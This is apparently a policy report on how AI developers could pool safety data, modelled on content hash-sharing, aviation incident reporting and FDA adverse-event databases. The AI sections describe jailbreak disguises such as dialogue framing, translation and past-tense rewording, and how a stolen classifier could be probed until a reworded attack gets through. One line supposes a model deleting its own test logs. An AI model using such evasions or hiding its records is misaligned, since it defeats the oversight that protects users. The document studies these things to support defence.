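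Lantern also offers some evidence on free riding. Only 15 of its 31 companies shared signals in 2025, up from eight the year before. But companies can also meet their obligations by commenting on other members' signals or reporting what they did with them, and 23 companies met the standard overall. An AI pool could adopt a similar rule, so that a small developer with few attacks to contribute could instead test other members' attacks on its own model and report which ones worked. Those results are needed to tell how many weaknesses models share.

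### The content-cartel objection

In 2008 the IWF mistakenly put the cover of *Virgin Killer*, an album by the band Scorpions, on its list of child-abuse images. British internet providers blocked the Wikipedia page that showed it, and most people in the UK temporarily could not edit Wikipedia at all. If only one provider had made the mistake, its customers could have switched to another.

Such mistakes are harder to rule out with terrorist material. An image of child abuse is harmful wherever it appears, but a video of a bombing may be propaganda on one page and evidence of a war crime on another, with the same hash on both. About 91% of the hashes in GIFCT's database are labeled by type of behavior, and three-quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts, probably the category on which reasonable people disagree most. Members can record whether they agree with an entry, but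 by the end of 2024 they had done so for only about 2% of the hashes. Nearly all of that feedback was favorable, but it covers too few hashes to show whether members would agree with the rest.

Outsiders also can't inspect the list, because a hash is unreadable. This protects victims and keeps propaganda out of circulation, but a journalist whose footage keeps disappearing can't check whether it is listed. Sometimes even the contributor can't check an entry, because companies delete the original after a set period to comply with privacy law. They can then withdraw the hash, but don't have to.

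Douek calls such arrangements "content cartels", meaning that platforms agree "to work together to remove content or actors from their services without adequate oversight". Part of Douek's argument is that they expand to cover content whose definition is less and less certain. Companies first cooperated against child abuse, where almost everyone agreed on the definition. In 2016 they hesitated to do the same for terrorism, because the definition was disputed and they expected governments to demand access to any central database. They agreed by the end of that year, after European legislators threatened to regulate them. By 2020 politicians and researchers were citing the earlier successes to propose similar cooperation against foreign influence campaigns, faked videos and hate speech.

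Cooperation also benefits the companies, because if they all remove the same material, none of them has to defend a difficult decision alone. Without cooperation, they might have competed to find better ways to detect the material, and users would have had a choice of standards. Douek accepts the need for cooperation, since offenders move between platforms and competition won't stop them, but objects to companies increasing their joint power over speech without becoming more accountable for it.

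GIFCT's categories have widened since then. They originally covered only groups on a United Nations sanctions list. In 2019 GIFCT added footage that attackers broadcast, and after a review in 2021 it added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda documents. Each addition has been easy to defend.

### What the members reply

The companies' main reply is that they share information, not decisions. Adding a hash to GIFCT's database doesn't remove anything from another platform, because each member applies its own rules to the matches it finds. Lantern has stricter rules, which forbid automatic enforcement and require staff to review a signal both before sharing it and before acting on it. Companies withdrew 44,210 of their own signals in 2025. If the suspected offender is a minor, the details go only to the company directly concerned.

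This would be a good answer if companies had the staff to review each match. NCMEC's triple review may be a better safeguard, since it happens before an entry can spread and the reviewers don't work for a company that wants to look tough. But NCMEC can do this partly because its analysts judge one type of material under fairly clear definitions.

GIFCT has made only modest reforms to outside scrutiny. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube hold permanent seats on its board, and the other members elect up to two more companies, according to GIFCT's *Governance*. In November 2026, GIFCT was preparing to add another elected seat. A committee of academics, campaigners and government officials advises the board, and GIFCT announced a new advisory council the same month, according to GIFCT's *News*. Advisers can criticize the board's decisions but can't reverse them, so these changes give more influence to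 smaller companies than to the public.

The consultancy BSR, which assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that more openness could help offenders evade the system, discourage companies from joining and encourage governments to demand users' data. It suggested publishing some information and sharing other details only with a select group. An independent auditor in that group could check a random sample of entries against the originals, provided the companies kept enough of them. If 1,000 entries contained no mistakes, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of the list was wrong. For GIFCT, that would still allow up to about 1,200 wrongly listed items.

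An AI pool would need such an auditor at least as much. If six developers train their models to refuse the same questions, a user who gets a refusal can't tell whether a shared entry caused it, and has no deleted post on which to base an appeal.

### Looking for the hash of a jailbreak

Hashes work when the same item reappears almost unchanged and the recipient only needs to recognize it. Most AI safety data meets neither condition. An attacker can take the smoke-alarm request disguised as dialogue for a play, move the scene to a submarine and write it in Tagalog. An exact hash of the original won't match the new version, even though the trick is the same.

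An embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a passage's meaning, is the nearest thing to a perceptual hash for text. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, even in different languages if the model has learned both. But a match loose enough to catch the submarine may also catch a real playwright's scene about a fire. Embeddings are also much less private than hashes, because researchers have reconstructed short texts almost word for word from them. Even a perfect match would only let a company block the request, and wouldn't teach the model how to answer it.

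Lantern's members don't rely on fingerprints for this. In 2025 they shared 32,729 keywords and prompts for generative AI, which recipients can presumably read and adapt. AI developers could do the same with their attacks, or share something derived from their records:

| What a firm shares | What stays private | What others learn about the firm | What the raw data would have added |
|---|---|---|---|
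| Categories of attack, such as "put the request in the past tense" | Users' words and the model's replies | That the method probably worked on its model | The exact wording that worked |
| Test results, such as "14 successes in 200 attempts" | The prompts and replies | How weak its product is | A way to reproduce and repair the fault |
| A trained classifier | Individual conversations, mostly | Where it draws the line between allowed and forbidden | The reasons for each decision, and examples to train on |
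| Rewritten examples | The people in the original case | The attack and the weakness it exploits | Details that may have caused the failure |
| Changes to a jointly trained model | The records, which never leave the firm | Traces of the records, unless the firm masks them | The chance to check the data for mistakes |

Categories are easy to share and work in any language, since a recipient can write its own examples. They can't replace the prompts entirely, because the most effective disguise usually differed from model to model in Chang and colleagues' experiments. Rewritten examples, such as the nurse's question moved to an invented clinic, keep more of the detail than categories do.

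Of the items on the list, test results are the most embarrassing for a company to share and the least useful to a competitor's engineers. An intermediary could publish only averages, but those conceal little in a small group. If an attack works 2%, 4% and 9% of the time on three companies' models, the average is 5%. The first company can work out that the other two rates add up to 13%, and any two companies that share their results with each other can calculate the third's exactly.

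### Sharing a classifier

A classifier is a model trained to sort inputs, here into dangerous and harmless. One company could train one on thousands of private logs and give the finished classifier to the others. It can recognize attacks that weren't in the logs, including many reworded ones, so it is the closest equivalent for text of the perceptual hashes used for pictures.

Platforms already share moderation tools. The Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* covers classifiers for detecting child exploitation as well as exchanges of hashes and keywords. Douek describes how Taringa!, a Latin American social network, adopted a tool from Google's Jigsaw that scores comments for "toxicity". Researchers worried that the tool treated marginalized communities unfairly. A platform that adopts another company's tool may also adopt its biases, without seeing the training examples that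 caused them.

Classifiers also make many more mistakes than hashes. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests will include 100 attacks. The classifier will catch 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be correct. A developer could reasonably use those flags to choose which requests to examine more closely, but not to refuse every flagged request.

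The classifier could also be stolen. An attacker with a copy could try thousands of rewordings until one got through, without any company noticing and closing the account. Members could instead keep the classifier on an intermediary's server and send requests to it, but the intermediary would then see what all their customers write.

### Training without moving the data

Federated learning lets several companies train one model together while each keeps its own records. A coordinator sends every company the same starting model. Each trains its copy on its private data for a short time and sends back only the changes to the model's weights. The coordinator averages the changes, giving more influence to companies with more data, updates the model and repeats the process:

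New weight = old weight + (n₁d₁ + n₂d₂ + n₃d₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of examples at three companies, and d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the changes each proposes to one weight. If companies with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 examples propose changes of +0.04, −0.02 and +0.10, the weight rises by 0.028.

The changes can reveal some of the data behind them, and in some settings researchers have used them to reconstruct training examples. Companies can reduce the risk by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total. If one company adds 7 to its figure and another subtracts 7 from its own, the coordinator can't work out either figure but still gets the right total.

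The bigger obstacle for frontier developers is that everyone must train the same model. Their products have different designs and secret weights, so averaging changes across them is impossible. They could instead train a small classifier together and run it beside each product. It would learn from all their attack logs without any company having to hand its logs over.

The companies would first have to agree on what counts as an attack, and they would not be able to inspect one another's data. If one company's grader had mislabeled its insulin answers, the others would never see those answers, and masking would make it hard even for the coordinator to tell which company's changes were at fault. The tests that each company keeps out of the pool would be almost the only protection against such errors.

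## Aviation safety reporting and pooled flight data

Unlike online platforms, which exchange fingerprints of other people's material, airlines pool records of their own operations, including their mistakes. American aviation has two systems for collecting such records. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects accounts from individuals, such as a pilot who descended too early. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) collects data from companies, including recordings from their aircraft. ASIAS is the closest precedent for rival AI developers pooling their operating data, while ASRS is more a model for collecting reports from the people who work for them.

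### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. They misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

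The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting program the following spring. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their certificates, so they had good reason not to report their own mistakes to it. The agency recognized that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. It therefore asked NASA to run the system, since NASA had researchers who studied human error and no power to punish anyone. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on April 15, 1976, with FAA funding.

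### From a dispatcher's complaint to an alert

An airline dispatcher, who plans flights from the ground, sent NASA a two-sentence report about a problem with a program called Flightkeys in April 2026. The program kept showing official notices to pilots that the dispatcher couldn't find in a second system or on the government's website. Such notices warn of hazards like closed runways, so false ones could cause needless detours or lead staff to ignore real ones.

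According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, staff stamp each report with the date, and two analysts read it within five working days to decide how urgent it is. If several people have reported the same event, the analysts combine their accounts. They may also phone the reporter for clarification. They then remove anything that could identify the people involved and return the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and address, as a receipt, and NASA keeps no copy of it. Reports that the analysts select for the public database get a more detailed analysis and a final check, and NASA destroys the originals.

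On July 20, ASRS sent the dispatcher's report to the maker of Flightkeys, with copies to the FAA, accident investigators, airline associations and pilots' unions. The alert, *Flightkeys Program Anomalies* (Hooey, 2026), gives the month, the reporter's job and the complaint, but leaves out the airline, the place and the exact date. It names the software because otherwise nobody could fix it. Someone in the industry might guess the airline from the two systems it uses, but would still not know which dispatcher had complained. Hooey, who directs ASRS, warns that it doesn't have enough details to assess whether the report is accurate or how serious the problem is.

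The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can't order anyone to fix anything. It issues bulletins about urgent hazards and notices about lesser ones, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly call. Recipients do sometimes act. After a notice in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that marked pavement closed to aircraft. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle at a navigation beacon, and arranged a correction.

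The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now usually receives more than 10,000, according to NASA. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, 53% of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts.

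Reading so many reports is expensive because it requires experts. In an older interview with the news organization InvestigateWest, the system's director at the time said its funding had been flat since 1997. Experts read every report but fully processed only about 20% of them.

### What the reporter gets in return

Reporters get two kinds of protection, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA may not use an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, to take enforcement action against someone. It may still learn of the same event from another source, such as a controller who saw a pilot climb through an assigned altitude. In that case it can find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

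- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is the proof, so the step that protects the reporter's identity also provides the evidence for the waiver.

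Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA leaves names in when it sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. The protection is therefore strongest for near misses and minor violations, where learning what happened is worth more than punishing someone, and it does little for a reckless pilot. The waiver also covers only FAA penalties, so an injured passenger could still sue.

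For other reports, NASA backs its promise of confidentiality by returning the identification strip and destroying the original report, which leaves it with no name to give a court or an official who presses for one. The FAA wrote in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality while NASA had run it.

### How rival airlines pool flight data

The FAA and the aviation industry launched ASIAS in October 2007, according to the program. Airlines contribute two main kinds of private record. One is data from recorders that log an aircraft's altitude, speed and other measurements on ordinary flights. Airlines study this data for patterns such as landing too fast. The other is safety reports that employees file with their own airline. A committee from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA reviews these reports.

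The airlines send this material to the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that also runs a research center for the FAA. As a trusted intermediary outside the competing airlines, MITRE removes identifying details, combines the airlines' data with radar, weather and airport data, and gives members the results through online dashboards. An executive board directs MITRE's use of the airlines' data, which is limited to sharing safety information. ASIAS looks for trends and does not evaluate individual events, although a member can request a broader analysis prompted by one.

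The pooled employee reports are so strictly confidential that the NTSB could get only high-level summaries of them when it investigated a crash that had killed 67 people.

The dashboards let an airline compare itself with others without learning which airline did what. Suppose an airline has 90 unstable approaches, where the aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before landing, in 60,000 flights, or 15 per 10,000. The members together have 4,200 in 6 million, or 7 per 10,000. The airline learns that its rate is about twice the norm and that it should look at its training or routes. With dozens of airlines in the pool, it can infer almost nothing about any one of them from the total. An average across a handful of AI developers could reveal more about each one.

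PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, reviewed ASIAS data every month to compare itself with other airlines, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The figures became available three to six months after airlines submitted their data, so they could help spot slow trends but came too late for urgent warnings.

ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024. The 2024 participants included 45 airlines, 15 helicopter organizations and more than 150 organizations from general aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines and the military. This growth suggests that airlines don't think the pool reveals much commercially valuable information, though they also keep a lot of information from rivals by letting only MITRE see the raw data.

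### How much safer did this make flying?

In a related group, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, government and industry choose safety improvements and airlines commit to adopting them. The team cut the risk of death in American commercial aviation by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit that describes ASIAS as an outgrowth of the team's work.

ASIAS can't explain most of the decline because it began in the last 15 months of that period, and ASRS had already been running for 22 years when the period started. At best, the figure is evidence for studying accidents together and agreeing on what to change. Even that is uncertain, because other safety changes were happening too. By 2005, the FAA required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, the type of crash that destroyed TWA 514. Airlines were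 also replacing older aircraft. Joint safety work probably contributed to some of these changes, so its effect is difficult to separate from theirs.

Fatal airline crashes are also so rare that the yearly count varies a lot by chance. If the risk were constant at an average of two fatal crashes a year, about one year in seven would have none and about as many would have four or more. The size of the fall therefore depends on which years one compares.

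There is better evidence that ASRS changed particular rules and practices. NASA says ASRS reports contributed a good deal to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from nonessential activity during critical parts of a flight. The reports also helped shape training in crew teamwork. But NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

ASRS also cannot show whether flying is becoming safer, because the number of reports depends on how often people choose to report as well as how often things go wrong. If 100 crews fly too low and 20% report it, ASRS gets 20 reports. If safety improves so that only 40 crews fly too low, but half of them report it, ASRS still gets 20. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, and had returned to 106,087 by 2023, but none of these figures gives the risk per flight.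 Databases of drug side effects have the same problem. Flight recorders avoid this problem because they run whether or not anything goes wrong, so ASIAS can count both the events and the flights.

### What the records showed before the Washington collision

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following a published route along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying at the route's 200-foot limit along the east bank would have passed about 75 feet below an airplane on a normal approach.

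Several systems already held records of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport. The NTSB collected them after the crash:

| Record | Close calls or encounters near the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to their airlines | 85, February 2020 to October 2024 | The airlines and ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26, January 2011 to August 2023 | The FAA's air traffic branch and ASIAS |
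| Controllers' compulsory reports | 90, March 2013 to March 2024 | The FAA's air traffic branch and ASIAS |
| ASRS | 33, 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports | None, October 2019 to February 2025 | The Army |
| Radar data analyzed by ASIAS | 15,214 within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | The FAA's air traffic branch and ASIAS, but nobody routinely added it up |

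Some of the reports probably describe the same events. In April 2024 an airline pilot told ASRS about passing about 300 feet above a helicopter while landing, without any warning from controllers, and suggested separating airplanes and helicopters better. An earlier report described a pilot swerving around a helicopter at about 400 feet while approaching runway 33.

The table also shows how much voluntary reports miss. In 210 of the radar encounters, about 65 a year, the aircraft came within 600 feet horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Airline pilots filed about 18 reports a year. Even if each report had described a different one of these encounters, pilots would have reported fewer than three in ten. Although radar counts include cases where a pilot could see the other aircraft and had agreed to stay clear of it, they don't depend on pilots choosing to file reports.

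Army helicopters in the area often flew too close to airliners and above the height limit, but their pilots hardly used the Army's reporting systems, so the number of reports would have made the Army look like the safest operator there. The Army also didn't analyze its helicopters' flight data for safety or take part in ASIAS, although MITRE had been extending the program to helicopter operators since 2020.

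Comparing rates could also mislead. Airliners carry a system that orders the pilot to climb or descend if a collision seems likely. Near Reagan National there were 13.9 of these orders per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, so the airport looked safer than average by this measure. But the system gives no such orders below 900 feet, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. ASIAS had identified some risk near bridges farther from the runway, but its main measure provided no data closer in, where the danger was greatest. A milder warning works at lower altitudes, but about half the airliners using the airport weren't set up to record it.

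Controllers at the airport noticed the danger but couldn't fix it. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in almost the same place in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or eliminating that part of the route, and they repeated the proposal in later years. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the board chairwoman's testimony to Congress, describes how managers in the FAA's air traffic branch failed to act and gave the group little explanation. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark dangerous spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying such marks were for hazards on the airport's surface.

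FAA software flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The agency's reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers had reported several close calls. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken the rules, and a frightening encounter could be legal because the rules allowed pilots to keep clear of each other by sight.

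The NTSB attributed the accident partly to the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to regularly review the routes and the available data, and its failure to act on recommendations. The pool failed despite having enough data. PSA could compare itself with other airlines but couldn't see the radar data, and helicopter operators often didn't know that they had triggered a warning in an airliner. One operator changed its procedures after finding out.

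The FAA also had no standard definition of a close encounter. Price (2026) told the NTSB in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that ASIAS's first estimates of the number of encounters conflicted with later ones. The board has since recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition, publish a database of encounters and promptly notify everyone involved in one. The FAA removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts in March 2025, six weeks after the crash.

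Promises not to punish people also had limited effect. Controllers at the airport said they felt comfortable using their confidential reporting system, but some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems. One safety specialist would not talk to investigators until her retirement was final.

### Would this work for AI developers?

The Frontier Model Forum says AI developers can learn from the aviation and nuclear energy industries how to share information. It also points out that a duty to report incidents doesn't create the ability to respond to them, and the Washington collision is a good example. But the Forum's brief doesn't propose an AI version of ASRS or ASIAS, and some of the conditions that helped those systems succeed apply to AI better than others.

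US aviation has a common regulator, the FAA, which licenses pilots, certifies aircraft, controls the airspace and pays for ASRS. Because the FAA imposes the penalties itself, it can credibly promise to waive them. AI developers in the United States answer to several agencies and a growing number of state reporting laws, and a waiver from one authority would not bind the others. Congress could create a broader waiver, but it would have to decide how far to limit private lawsuits.

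The waiver would also need to be different. Pilots report partly to protect their licenses, but AI engineers have no license to lose and are more likely to fear being fired or sued for revealing a trade secret. An AI version of ASRS would have to protect reporters from their employers, which the FAA's waiver doesn't attempt. Removing names would also be less effective, because many dispatchers could have filed a given report, but perhaps only five people know that a certain unreleased model deleted its own test logs. An intermediary could make the reporter harder to identify by delaying the alert, leaving out details or waiting for a second report, but each of these would make the alert less useful.

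A single regulator also has a conflict of interest. The FAA's air traffic branch both approved the helicopter route and received the proposals to move it, and an independent board was needed to establish publicly that the agency had been at fault. Developers running their own pool would have the same conflict, so they would need an outside investigator with access to the records.

**Standard equipment.** Two airlines that fly the same type of aircraft can learn from faults found in each other's planes, and altitude means the same thing on both. AI developers build different models and replace them every few months. With a delay of three to six months, like ASIAS's, a developer might learn about a fault in a model it no longer sells. But many weaknesses carry over between models, as the jailbreak experiments showed.

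The environments that AI agents work in may be easier to compare than the models. The danger in Washington came from a route that every airline's pilots had to fly over. AI agents from different companies likewise use the same websites, payment systems and office software. If a bank's confirmation page leads three companies' agents to make a payment twice, each company may blame its own model until someone combines the records.

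To compare rates, developers would have to agree on what to count. They might count the cases per 10,000 sessions in which an agent sends money, messages or files to an outsider without permission. Flight recorders measure altitude similarly across airlines, but each developer uses its own software to detect unauthorized actions. Suppose two developers' agents each misbehave in 10 sessions out of 10,000, and one developer's monitor catches 90% of the cases while the other's catches 30%. The developer with the better monitor would report a rate of 9, three times the other's, even though the agents misbehave equally often. A jointly trained classifier would remove much of this distortion, but it would still miss any failure that nobody had trained it to recognize, as the collision warnings did below 900 feet.

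A plane crash can make passengers nervous about flying with any airline, and airlines rarely advertise themselves as safer than their rivals. AI developers do compete on safety, though a catastrophe would probably still harm all of them. But if one developer's agent sends a retailer's customers refunds they weren't owed, the retailer may switch to a competitor. Aviation is therefore a stronger precedent for pooling records of the most serious near misses than for pooling records of everyday failures, even though everyday failures are more numerous and would give better statistics.

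**Professional norms.** Pilots' and controllers' unions help run the reporting programs, and the FAA officially treats a report as a sign of a constructive attitude. AI developers' staff have no comparable tradition of reporting to a body outside the company. But these norms can be weak in aviation too. The Army's pilots were trained professionals flying in some of the country's busiest airspace, yet the brigade's safety manager said that none had filed a hazard report in the year before the crash. According to research that Homendy cites, pilots commonly stay silent because reporting takes effort, they fear the consequences, or they doubt that anything will change.

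AI developers could address the last of these with fairly little effort. ASRS asks recipients of its alerts for feedback but doesn't require it. An AI pool could require members to answer each alert within 30 days, explaining what they had changed or why they had changed nothing, and the intermediary could publish the number of alerts still unanswered. If a member rejected the same warning year after year, as the FAA did with the helicopter route, the outside investigator would at least know which warning to examine.

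## Adverse-event databases for drugs and medical devices

Drugs have no equivalent of a flight recorder, which runs whether or not anything goes wrong, so regulators depend on people to report harm they suspect a medicine has caused. In the United States, these reports go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its drug database goes back to 1969 and covers every manufacturer's products using the same medical vocabulary. Because manufacturers must report to the regulator, this is incident reporting rather than pooling. But anyone can search the database, so each company can compare reports about its own products with those about its rivals'.

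### What goes into a drug report

Doctors, pharmacists and patients can voluntarily report a suspected side effect to the FDA or the manufacturer. A manufacturer that receives a report must forward it to the FDA (De, *Reporting and Public Viewing of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)*, slides by an FDA official). The deadline depends on how serious and unexpected the event is, and the most urgent reports are due within 15 days. Serious events include deaths, hospital stays, disabilities and birth defects.

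A report can give the patient's age and sex, the suspected drug, any other drugs the patient was taking, the outcome and a free-text account. The manufacturer or the FDA codes the event using MedDRA, an international dictionary of medical terms, so that "threw up all night" and "emesis" are filed under the same heading.

Many reports are incomplete. In the FDA's drug database, only 54% of reports give the patient's sex and 60% give the age (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026, *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*). Consumers file about half of the reports and physicians a quarter. Product names can also be ambiguous. De warns that "Acidex" can mean either of two stomach drugs, so a report that gives only the brand name may be counted against the wrong drug.

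In March 2026 the FDA began moving seven databases, which together received about 6 million reports a year, into one Adverse Event Monitoring System. It started with drugs, vaccines and cosmetics and planned to add medical devices by the end of May. The new system publishes reports as they come in, whereas the old drug database published them quarterly. The seven databases cost about $37 million a year to run, or roughly $6 a report, excluding what manufacturers spend preparing them.

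Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's advice to drug and device companies, warns that centralizing the reports will make it easier for plaintiffs' lawyers to search for patterns. A disclaimer gives the companies some protection, because users must accept that a report is not an admission of fault before they use the database. Reed Smith, another law firm, suggests that defense lawyers use the disclaimer to challenge experts who read too much into the data. An AI developer would face the same legal risk from a public database, and would have good reason to write its reports as blandly as the rules allowed.

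### Devices, hospitals and confidential reports

The rules for medical devices put duties on hospitals as well as manufacturers. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets them out:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused or contributed to | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again | FDA | 30 days |
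| Manufacturer | Events that need urgent action to protect public health | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital or nursing home | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or nursing home | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Under the malfunction rule, device manufacturers must report near misses when the possible harm is serious enough. If an infusion pump stops and a nurse notices before the patient is harmed, the manufacturer must still report the fault once it learns of it. Some manufacturers can send quarterly summaries of malfunctions instead of individual reports, and hospitals don't have to report malfunctions. For AI, the Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses are better suited to voluntary sharing.

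Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can also confidentially send accounts and analyses of their errors to patient-safety organizations, which compare cases from many hospitals and advise on prevention. Injured patients generally can't obtain this material or use it in a malpractice suit. The protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record, so a patient can still sue over what happened. The hospital must still file any required device report.

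AI developers could divide their records in a similar way. If an agent emailed a retailer's customers an unapproved refund offer, a public database could hold the basic facts, and the developer could send its analysis of the failed confirmation step to a protected intermediary. Other developers could then learn from the analysis, which is the most useful part of the record, without the retailer's lawyers getting it.

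### Several reports of one event

A patient and a doctor may both report the same reaction. If the doctor also publishes the case in a journal, several manufacturers of the drug may each find the article and report the reaction again. Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, examined 2,297 reports by hand at the FDA and judged 901 to be duplicates describing 237 events, one of which had 21 reports. The sample came from 12 safety reviews, in which the share of duplicates ranged from none to 94%, so it doesn't give a figure for the whole database. Panajotovikj and Mestres used software to remove duplicates from all 26.3 million drug reports that the FDA had received by the end of 2025, leaving 20.3 million.

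Duplicates are hard to recognize because the details differ. Only 16% of the duplicate sets in the FDA sample agreed on all seven of the items that the researchers compared, such as age, country and outcome. The medical terms matched in only 29% of the sets, although everyone was using the same dictionary. (A single extra symptom in one report counted as a mismatch.)

Software can compare the free-text accounts instead. At one setting, it identified 96% of duplicate pairs and wrongly matched 6% of randomly chosen pairs of reports about separate events. But reports about the same drug problem resemble one another. When Janiczak and colleagues compared reports within a single safety review, a setting that identified 92% of the duplicates also wrongly matched 30% of the other pairs. A hundred separate reports form 4,950 pairs, so at that rate the software would produce about 1,500 false matches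 that somebody would have to check.

### How a signal is found

FDA staff look for drugs whose reports mention some event unusually often. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

Ratio = (share of the drug's reports that mention the event) / (share of all other drugs' reports that mention it)

Suppose the database holds these reports:

| | Reports that mention the event | All reports | Share |
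|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 20 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 100,000 | 0.005 |

The ratio is 0.02 / 0.005, or 4. If drug A's reports mentioned the event at the same rate as reports for other drugs, about five of them would mention it, but 20 do.

Small numbers can produce a high ratio by chance, so analysts set further conditions. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* applies the usual ones to Japanese data: a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and here it is about 43. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.6 to 6.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A database contains so many drug-event combinations that some will still meet these conditions by chance, and the study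 of Japanese data corrects for this.

A ratio of 4 means that the event makes up four times as large a share of drug A's reports as of other drugs' reports. It doesn't mean that people who take drug A are four times as likely to suffer the event, because the table would look the same whether 10,000 people had taken the drug or 10 million. The ratio also doesn't show that the drug caused the event, since the disease or another medicine might be responsible.

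The ratio can also change when the danger hasn't. If news coverage of drug A's tendency to cause nausea prompts 4,000 more reports of nausea, the 20 reports of the event are now out of 5,000. Their share falls to 0.004 and the ratio to 0.8, so the signal disappears. If publicity instead prompts 20 more reports of the event itself, the ratio rises to nearly 8. A signal is therefore a reason to read the individual reports and look for better evidence. When the FDA publishes a list of potential signals, it warns that listing a drug doesn't mean the agency has found that the drug carries the risk.

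Adverse-event reporting works best for rare and striking events that start soon after a patient begins treatment. If a 70-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, the family may never suspect the arthritis pills, so nobody files a report. AI incident reports would probably have the same bias. A user will complain about losing money to an agent's unauthorized payment but may not notice a year of slightly bad financial advice.

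### Cerivastatin, found in the data and left on the market

Bayer began selling the statin cerivastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in the United States in February 1998. It could cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that sometimes leads to kidney failure and death. In large trials of four other statins, rhabdomyolysis occurred about five times per 100,000 patient-years, hardly more often than with a placebo. Companies had typically tested a statin for only several thousand patient-years before approval, so even one case would have been unlikely at that rate.

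The reports eventually showed a very large difference between cerivastatin and the other statins. Psaty, Furberg and colleagues (2004), in *Potential for Conflict of Interest*, cite 3,339 reports of rhabdomyolysis in people taking statins between 1990 and early 2002. Cerivastatin accounted for 1,899 of them, or 57%, but for only 2% of American statin prescriptions in roughly the same period. It therefore had about 65 times as many reports per prescription as the other statins. Biased reporting could explain a ratio of 2 or 3, but hardly one this large.

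Bayer withdrew cerivastatin in August 2001. By late May 1998, about a hundred days after launch, it already knew of six American cases, five of them in patients who also took gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats. Later that year the label advised doctors generally to avoid combining statins with fibrates, the class that includes gemfibrozil, but Bayer didn't completely rule out combining cerivastatin with gemfibrozil until December 1999. Around then, its scientists used the FDA's database to compare cerivastatin with other statins, including a competitor's drug, atorvastatin. In March 2000 they reported internally that cerivastatin substantially raised the risk even when patients took it without gemfibrozil. Four months later the FDA approved a higher dose. As far as Psaty and colleagues could find, Bayer never published the analysis.

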